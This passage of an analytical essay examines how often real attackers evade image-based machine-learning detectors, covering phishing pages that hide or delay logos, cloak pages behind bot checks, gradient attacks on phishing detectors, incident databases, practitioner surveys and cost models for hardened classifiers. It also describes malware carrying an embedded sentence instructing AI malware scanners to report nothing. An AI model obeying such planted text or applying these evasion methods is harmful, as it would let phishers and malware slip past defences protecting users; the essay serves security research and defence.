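To find out whether the changes themselves cause errors, Ji and colleagues applied them to logos from 110 popular websites. They also tried small changes computed with full access to the models. Both kinds of change seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos. Detectors that compare whole screenshots still flagged the pages but often named the wrong brand.

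Phishers can still evade newer detectors by leaving out the logo. A logo detector then has nothing to compare, though the page also loses the trust that comes with a famous brand. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of phishing pages that had a generic design and no logo. One such page, aimed at Korean speakers, showed only email and password fields and a warning that the account was restricted. The paper's own system, which also considers how the page behaves and what its code does, caught 56%.

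### Pages that scanners never reach

Many phishers now leave the page unchanged and stop the detector from opening it. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied emails that had passed every commercial filter at five travel-industry companies. Employees reported the emails between January and October 2024, and experts confirmed that 5,181 were malicious. Of these, 1,551 led to a working page with a fake login form.

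The most common defence against scanners was a test that distinguishes people from automated programs. Of 1,267 emails that the researchers linked to password theft, 943 (74.4%) led to pages behind a free service that ordinary websites use to keep bots out. A scanner that fails the test never reaches the phishing page. Other pages asked for a code sent in a separate message or checked whether the visitor was one of the intended victims.

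In such cases the image model receives a harmless picture, so, as with the fallen stop sign, a more robust model would not help. But the victim may see an excellent copy of the real login page. Of 1,137 emails that led to imitations of the companies' own login pages, 339 led to pages that loaded images such as the logo directly from the real organisation's website.

Boulila and colleagues also found real attackers subtly changing how pages look. On 167 pages, linked to 103 of the emails, a short piece of code shifted all the colours slightly. The researchers think this could be meant to defeat tools that compare a page's appearance with the original. It did not defeat their own tool, which works mainly with shades of grey.

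This is the best evidence so far that some attackers prefer changes that people will hardly notice. But the pages are only a small part of the collection, and the phishers applied the same shift to every page, which requires no gradient and no knowledge of the detector's model. The user studies also suggest that a stronger shift might have deceived people nearly as well. A subtle shift had no downside for these phishers, so their use of one doesn't show that they needed it.

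This sample is biased in the opposite direction from the 2022 sample. It includes only emails that made an employee suspicious, so pages that deceived everyone are missing. Boulila and colleagues had no access to the filters' inner workings and could not determine which technique got an email through. They also do not establish that the filters compared pictures.

Boulila and colleagues could test the cause directly for 35 emails in which the phishers had hidden the web address in a deliberately faulty QR code. Phones could still read the code and open the page, but two of three leading commercial filters failed to find the address. They told the filters' makers, who corrected the problem. Like the Chinese porn sellers who used unusual QR codes, the phishers had found a difference between how security software and users' phones read the codes.

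### Logos that appear late

Phishers can also exploit timing, because detectors take a screenshot soon after opening a page, often before a typical page has finished loading. Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested phishing pages designed to show the logo late, either bit by bit or as a blurred image that gradually sharpens. The victim soon sees a normal logo, but in the detector's screenshot it is missing or incomplete.

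The researchers started with 991 phishing pages collected in May 2025. PhishIntention recognised only 125 without an attack, largely because the others imitated brands outside its list or were too new. After they removed pages that did not load properly offline, 24 remained for the main test.

When the logo was still invisible or only a quarter visible, the detection rate of PhishIntention and a related detector, Phishpedia, fell from 100% to 0% on the 24 pages. PhishLLM, which uses a language model to identify the brand, still caught about 30%. Delaying the logo slightly improved detection by VisualPhishNet, which looks at the whole page. Yuan, Rado and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of its matching process that an attacker could easily get round.

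The sample is small. A detector with a true detection rate of $p$ under this attack would miss 24 independent pages in a row with probability $(1-p)^{24}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 12%, so the result shows that the detection rate fell very low, but not that it fell to zero. The researchers also chose when during the delay to take screenshots, whereas a real phisher would have to guess when the detector takes its picture.

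A preliminary test on all 125 pages measured the effect of blur more directly. The researchers turned whole screenshots into coarse blocks, a change anyone would notice. PhishIntention missed 34% of the pages with blocks two pixels wide and 89% with blocks five pixels wide. This supports the idea that the blurry logos of 2022 could have caused the detector's low scores, although this test used a different detector and a slightly different kind of blur.

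In a survey, 247 people who did not know its purpose generally noticed something unusual only when parts of the page took more than three seconds to load. They trusted 70% of the altered pages. People are used to slow websites, so even those who notice a delay may not find it suspicious.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues do not report any phisher using this method on purpose. Researchers who had worked with a security company told them that the company has similar problems in practice, but slow pages can cause these without an attack. To counter the method, Yuan, Rado and colleagues built a browser extension that looks for code that delays parts of a page. A detector that waited longer would also catch many such pages, but every check would be slower.

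### Gradient-based attacks on the same detectors

Gradient-based attacks also work very well against this kind of detector. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, attacked PhishIntention and DynaPhish, a later system that adds new brands to the list by searching the web. They targeted the networks that find the logo, recognise the brand and decide whether the page asks for a password, and succeeded in 84.1% to 95.6% of cases.

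Earlier studies had reported a success rate of about 0%, thanks to a defence called StepReLU. A neural network normally passes each intermediate value $x$ through a simple function, $\max(0,x)$. StepReLU replaces this with a staircase,

$$f(x)=\max\!\left(0,\ \alpha\left\lceil \frac{x}{\alpha}\right\rceil\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the width of a step and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The staircase is flat everywhere except at the edges of the steps, so its derivative is almost always zero. Like the rounding in the deliberately worthless defence from the bird-or-bicycle contest, it hides the gradient without removing the model's errors, and an attacker who knows about it can work around it. Roh and colleagues also found that one earlier test had seemed to show some robustness because of a mistake in the code of the attack.

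They then tested complete detectors, from the screenshot to the final decision. The share of phishing pages that the detectors caught fell to between 3% and 33%. In some attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of only some of the networks. A simpler attack covered the logo and needed no inside knowledge.

The attacks were sometimes visible. Roh and colleagues require the phisher's logo to look almost identical to the real one, but accept that some of their changes may be noticeable. They reason that hardly anyone watches a detector at work, and that a phisher could remove a visible pattern soon after the page opens, before the victim notices it.

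The greater obstacle for a phisher is not knowing the model. Anyone can download PhishIntention, but security companies keep their detectors secret. A phisher could use a public detector as a substitute, since Ji and colleagues found that such changes carry over between the detectors they tested, but those were all published research models.

Slightly blurring each screenshot before the model processes it is a simple, partial defense against small computed changes. When Roh and colleagues tried this, their attacks succeeded less often, and accuracy on ordinary pages did not fall. Blurring doesn't help when a logo is missing or appears late, or when the scanner cannot open the page.

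Phishers currently have little to gain from using gradient-based attacks against detectors that rely on logos. Loading the logo late reduced PhishIntention's detection rate to zero in a small test and required no access to the model, while gradient-based attacks had a similar effect but required much more knowledge. The two studies used different pages, so comparing their figures would not reveal which method is stronger. Gradient-based attacks might become more attractive if detectors waited for the whole page to load, got past the tests for bots and recognised brands without a logo, because the easier methods would then stop working.

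## How often attackers use machine learning, and when a hardened model pays

A phisher who can evade a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to compute a gradient, so attacks that use machine learning should be rare. No available source measures the share of attacks on image models that use machine learning, a figure that would help researchers choose what to study. There is also only fragmentary evidence about the share of a model's inputs that come from attackers, which matters to a defender deciding whether to accept a hardened model's lower accuracy.

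### Incident databases

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no attacks that used gradients and no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. The idea for the search came from a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

How much this result proves depends on how many incidents in the database involve someone trying to fool a model, and Apruzzese and colleagues do not give that number in their talk. If there were only ten, there would be a 5% chance of finding none that used gradients even if 26% of all such attacks did. With 100 incidents, there would be the same 5% chance if the true share were about 3%.

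MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which includes case studies. An early list, *Case Studies Page*, has 11 titles. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 33 in October 2025, and the record numbers in *ATLAS* (2026) run to at least 54. The catalogue separates incidents, which involve real attackers, from exercises by researchers. It labels a technique "realized" once a real attacker has used it against an AI system. Because one incident is enough, the label doesn't indicate how common a technique is.

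At least four of the cases involve someone getting past a model that examines faces or logos:

| Target | Who did it | Method | Machine learning used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax system | Criminals | Generated video of another person's face | To make the video |
| Phishing detector | Criminals | Logos altered by hand | None |
| Commercial face identification service | MITRE's own testers | Physical attack designed with adversarial machine learning | To design the attack |
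| Remote identity checks | Testers at the company iProov | Live face swap | In a ready-made tool |

Real attackers carried out two of the four cases. The only case described as using adversarial machine learning was an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. This fits the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

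MITRE's recent additions provide little evidence about image classifiers. Thirteen consecutive records that it added between December 2025 and March 2026, five incidents and eight exercises, all concern language models or AI agents. In one incident, a prototype malicious program contained a sentence in plain English telling AI malware detectors to report that they had found nothing. The sentence did not work on the models that the security company Check Point tried, but writing it required no knowledge of gradients.

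An attacker who gains full access to a model may not need to alter pictures at all. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, and about 70% of them let outsiders change the contents. The stores held 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognising faces and objects. An attacker could download such a model and use it to compute adversarial examples, or replace it with a version that makes the desired mistake on ordinary pictures.

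### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues examined published attacks that other people had presented as real or practical. They count an attack as real only if it took place outside research, the target's owner did not want it, and the attacker meant harm. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, added some well-known papers, and looked for six problems:

- Easier route: the attacker would have to pass up a simpler way to reach the same goal.
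- Missed goal: the attack would not give a real attacker what they want.
- Outside remedy: the defender can largely prevent the attack with existing methods other than machine learning.
- Laboratory only: researchers tested the attack on selected data and did not consider the whole system.
- No malice: researchers attacked a realistic or real system, but it is unclear who else would want to.
- Disclosure: an outsider found the weakness and told the owner, who acted on it, and no malicious use may have occurred.

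| Case | Input | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding malware from the Cylance detector | Software | Disclosure |
| Copying a translation model | Text | Missed goal, laboratory only, no malice |
| Exposed data of a face recognition service | Faces | Disclosure |
| Hat that defeats face recognition | Faces | Easier route, missed goal, laboratory only |
| Evading the Proofpoint spam filter | Email | Missed goal, disclosure |
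| Tax fraud in China | Faces | Outside remedy |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's results | Searches | None |
| Sound that defeats speaker verification | Speech | Missed goal, outside remedy, laboratory only |

The hat has a printed sticker whose distorted pattern stops a system from recognising the wearer. Raff and colleagues object that the sticker works much less well on models other than the one its designers used, and that a system could crop it out of the picture. Anyone who sees the sticker can also infer that the wearer may be hiding their identity, though this objection is weaker where nobody watches the cameras. The sticker is plainly visible, and its weaknesses show that an attacker who does not need invisibility may still need to avoid suspicion.

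Of the three face recognition cases, only the tax fraud has a known criminal. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people set up a shell company, got into a local government's tax system and collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. Raff and colleagues say that the attackers stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to imitate a live person's responses. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how a virtual camera program then presented the video to the face recognition service. Raff and colleagues say the false invoices went to the government, while AVID and PromptRiskDB say they went to the shell company's supposed clients.

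AVID correctly classifies this as an adversarial example under the wide definition. None of the accounts mentions a person checking the video, so the attackers only needed something the system would accept. They used machine learning to produce the face, but there is no evidence in the accounts that they computed the recognition model's gradient. Someone can also run a deepfake program without understanding how it works.

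A model hardened against small pixel changes would probably not have stopped the attackers. The video showed the face the system expected, so the system's mistake was to treat a video as a live person. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints instead, or registering people in person and then giving them a digital key.

The eight cases cannot show what share of attacks use machine learning, because Raff and colleagues left out any ATLAS case that relied only on human effort, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. That was reasonable, since they wanted to assess attacks that use machine learning, but it leaves out many of the attacks that the total would have to include. The eight also include the Bing case, in which they say neither side needed any machine learning.

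### What practitioners report

A survey can uncover incidents that companies never publish. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports anonymous answers from 139 people who work with machine learning. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The largest groups worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), and 5.7% worked in computer vision.

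The questionnaire asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| A working model fooled by its input | 3 |
| Tampering with training data | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
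| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Two of the three reports of fooled models were about image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job applicants who sent many applications to learn what worked. So nobody in the survey described an attack on an image model that they were confident was deliberate, though the nine unclear answers could include one.

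One participant mentioned a simpler attack in answer to a different question. Users had tested comments to see which ones set off the company's abuse and spam filters, and had shared what they learned. This appears to be plain trial and error on text, and it was not among the 24 descriptions. If other participants also thought of such behaviour as ordinary misuse rather than circumvention, the survey undercounts simple attacks.

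The 17.3% is a share of participants, not of attacks or predictions. The question covered no fixed period, and one participant's system might have handled a thousand inputs and another's a billion. About half of participants (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack needs. For black-box attacks, which don't require access to the model, the share was 34.6%. These figures cover all kinds of data, not only images, and show where attacks are possible rather than how often they happen.

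The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make over the whole time a model was available:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |

The remaining participants gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 published black-box attacks. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only two needed fewer. Where the limit is below 100, most of these attacks would run out of queries, though the test-set attack might still succeed.

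Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers could not use them. They repeated the question about circumventions, but their published results do not include a count.

### Attacks that nobody records

To calculate what share of attacks use gradients, one would have to count the attacks that do and the attacks that don't. Databases contain only the attacks that someone noticed and reported, and the chance of that may differ between the two groups. Suppose a share $s$ of all attacks use gradients, and that such an attack enters the records with probability $r_g$, while any other attack does so with probability $r_o$. The share in the records is then

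$$\frac{s\,r_g}{s\,r_g+(1-s)\,r_o}.$$

If gradient attacks were 10% of all attacks but ten times less likely than others to be recorded, they would make up about 1% of recorded attacks. If they were ten times more likely to be recorded, they would make up 53%.

There are reasons to expect a bias in each direction. A successful invisible change leaves a normal-looking picture and an error that looks like any other, so the victim may never suspect an attack. The two participants with autonomous vehicles could not tell whether anyone had caused their errors. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with newly collected ones but had only 32 AI security incidents. According to the paper, published reports leave out important facts about the company and its AI application, which prevents a thorough study of the attackers'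 motives.

On the other hand, clever attacks are more interesting to write about than crude ones, and nobody files an incident report for every speckled advertisement. ATLAS counts the whole sample of phishing pages from 2022 as one case, the same as a single exercise by researchers.

The figures also depend on how an incident is defined. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD definition of an AI incident as an event that causes harm, which excludes failed attacks. Better figures may come from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. That duty applies from August 2026, but later amendments postpone the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

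Pustozerova and colleagues also write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a target model. Their September 2026 paper had contributors from industry and universities, so it is a useful sign of current expert opinion. However, they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Grosse and others for this claim, so it does not add a new count.

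### Filters with several layers

Real systems rarely rely on one model, which makes an attack on any single model less valuable. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that come in large numbers, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning models, which are the target of most research on attacks, are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

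An attacker has to get through all the layers. If $q_i$ is the chance of passing layer $i$ after passing the earlier ones, the chance of success is

$$Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_k.$$

Suppose a picture has a 20% chance of passing a check on the account, a 30% chance of passing a check on posting habits and a 50% chance of passing the image model. Its chance of passing all three is 3%. A perfect attack on the image model would raise this to 6%, but an account that always passed the first check would raise it to 15%. This attacker would do better to spend money on a more trustworthy account than on a better picture.

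Facebook's final decision also depends on several layers and is delayed. A black-box attacker learns little from a late response that may not depend on the image.

Layered defences can stop simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones. In the phishing sample, the attackers evaded the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detector identified the sites, according to MITRE's record. Raff and colleagues say that the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter left several other parts of the system untouched. Layered defences therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, but this alone does not show that the successful ones avoid gradients. A small website that screens uploads with one commercial service may have no other layer.

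Researchers have rarely studied these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars, and none measured human effort, although a real attacker's choice of method depends on it.

### AI tools in place of expertise

An attacker who knows no machine learning can now ask an AI system for help, which might make sophisticated attacks more common. The clearest evidence comes from an exercise that ATLAS published in late 2025, in which testers at iProov, a seller of biometric identity checks, used a deepfake to get past a check that asks new customers to show their face to a phone. They streamed the deepfake through a virtual camera that replaced the phone's own (PromptRiskDB, *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile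 KYC Verification*). The face-swap tools were widely available, and the exercise took place in a test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*).

iProov's chief scientist told SecurityBrief US that there had been "an explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months, driven largely by generative AI and cheap tools. The company has a commercial interest in this threat, and the statement comes with no count of attacks. The Chinese tax fraud shows that criminals were already using the same basic method several years earlier, so the change may be that more people can now do it.

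These tools let attackers make a convincing face without having the skill themselves. The tools do not reveal the target model's parameters, which attackers did not need in the exercise. The exercise therefore supports the claim that attackers need no knowledge of machine learning, but it is not evidence that they have begun to compute gradients.

Criminals and state-backed groups use language models for other parts of an attack. Another ATLAS record describes LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in 2025 and investigators linked to the Russian group APT28. The malware uses a language model to write commands for the infected computer. None of the thirteen recent records describes an attacker using an AI tool to compute an adversarial image.

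Current AI systems that write and run code can presumably carry out a published attack for someone who does not understand it. Free libraries already offered ready-made attacks in 2018, so this removes less of an obstacle than it may seem to. The attacker still needs access to the model, a good substitute for it, or enough queries. AI tools also make the alternatives easier, since a seller who can generate a new advertisement in seconds has less reason to perturb an old one. It is unclear whether these tools will raise or lower the share of attacks that use gradients.

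### The accuracy a defender can afford to lose

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of when a hardened classifier is worth its lower accuracy. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy on normal inputs, $z$ the accuracy lost through hardening, and $p$ the share of predictions that involve an attack. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two models cost the same when

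$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z).$$

On the left, the ordinary model gets a share $1-A$ of normal inputs wrong and fails against every attack. On the right, the hardened model gets a share $1-A+z$ of both wrong. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

$$c_a p(A-z)=c_n(1-p)z,$$

in which the left side is what hardening saves on attacks and the right side is what it costs on normal inputs. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that a defender should accept:

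$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

The general formula after Raff and colleagues' first equation omits a $z$, but their worked example gives the same result as the formula here. It assumes that the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of predictions involve an attack, and both kinds of error have the same cost. The denominator then equals that cost, so $z=pA=0.95$ percentage points, and a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

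Equal costs are often unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues point out. A person who receives a loan because of an ordinary error may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may move the money abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula gives

$$z=\frac{10\times0.01\times0.95}{0.99+0.10}\approx0.087,$$

and a hardened model with an accuracy of 86.3% is good enough. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the two unknown quantities, with $A$ fixed at 95%.

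| Share of predictions attacked | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss, in points | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.72 | 86.3% |
| 7.1% | 1 | 6.75 | 88.3% |
| 7.1% | 10 | 41.2 | 53.8% |

The 7.1% comes from a figure comparing models at different attack frequencies in the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues. It does not measure how often anyone attacks. It is about seven times the frequency in Raff and colleagues' example, so at equal costs it justifies about seven times the loss of accuracy.

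Real data on $p$ are scarce. The study of pornographic advertisements on two Chinese sites found one such advertisement in about every 930 pictures, or 0.11%. If missing an advertisement and wrongly blocking a photograph were equally bad, that rate would justify a loss of only 0.10 points for a model with 95% accuracy. But the study covered only pictures that had already appeared on the sites, so the share among all uploads may have been higher. A site may also consider one such advertisement much worse than one wrongly blocked photograph.

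### Attacks that hardening does not stop

The cost model assumes that every attack defeats the ordinary model and that the hardened model handles attacks as well as normal inputs. Both assumptions favour hardening. To relax them, let $G$ be the hardened model's advantage in accuracy on the inputs that attackers really send. The saving on attacks is then $c_a p\,G$, and the two models cost the same when

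$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{c_n\,z}{c_a\,G}.$$

In Bunzel's comparison on CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures and labels 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly. If the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the gain in accuracy on attacked pictures, $G$, is 0.7528. If errors on attacked and ordinary pictures are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile once attackers send more than 7.3% of the pictures. This is close to the 7.1% in the 2018 paper, but the models are different and the agreement is probably a coincidence. If an error on an attacked picture is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary picture, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

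That calculation applies only to attackers who make small changes within the norm bound. If attackers make visible changes instead, the hardened model may be only five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on those pictures. In that case, if errors on attacked and unaltered pictures are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when attackers send more than 54% of all pictures. If the hardened model is no more accurate on the attacked pictures, hardening isn't worthwhile however common attacks are. The hardened digit model that Engstrom and colleagues tested, for example, was worse than the ordinary one at recognising rotated and shifted digits.

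A defender therefore needs to know both what attackers send and how often. The thousands of visibly altered advertisements and phishing pages are better evidence about $G$ than about $p$. They are a reason to test a hardened model on blurred, cropped and speckled pictures before adopting it, because its score under the standard rules may be a poor guide to its advantage on such pictures.

Training costs raise the threshold further. Raff and colleagues say that hardening can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. With equal error costs $c$ and an extra training cost of $D$, their original assumptions imply that the defender breaks even after

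$$N=\frac{D}{c\,(pA-z)}$$

predictions. Suppose hardening costs an extra $1 million and half a point of accuracy, each error costs $1, and attackers account for 1% of predictions. The defender then needs about 222 million predictions to recover the money. A large social network may reach that number quickly, but a small company may not reach it before it has to train the model again. If $z$ exceeds $pA$, no number of predictions is enough.

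The model also treats $p$ as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. Some might give up when a hardened model blocks them, which lowers $p$. Others might send more pictures or switch to a kind of change that the hardened model does not resist. Raff and colleagues do not measure $p$ for any real system. They assign it values such as "low" and "medium" by judgement, and conclude that most companies should not build a hardened model yet.

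Hardening a model is more useful for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, because their attackers have more resources or more to gain. It is also more useful when thieves have already stolen a model or its data, and when a company installs the model on customers' own devices, where an attacker can take it apart. An ad blocker that runs in a reader's browser is an example of this last case.

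For everyone else, Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand to estimate an upper limit on the rate of attack. The reviewer checks only whether each label is right, so successful invisible attacks are counted too. If 2% of the sampled labels are wrong, successful attacks probably make up no more than about 2% of all decisions, even if attacks caused every error. Under the original assumptions, a company whose model is 99% accurate on normal pictures could then rule out any hardened model that is more than about 2 points less accurate on them, unless attacks cost the company more than ordinary errors.
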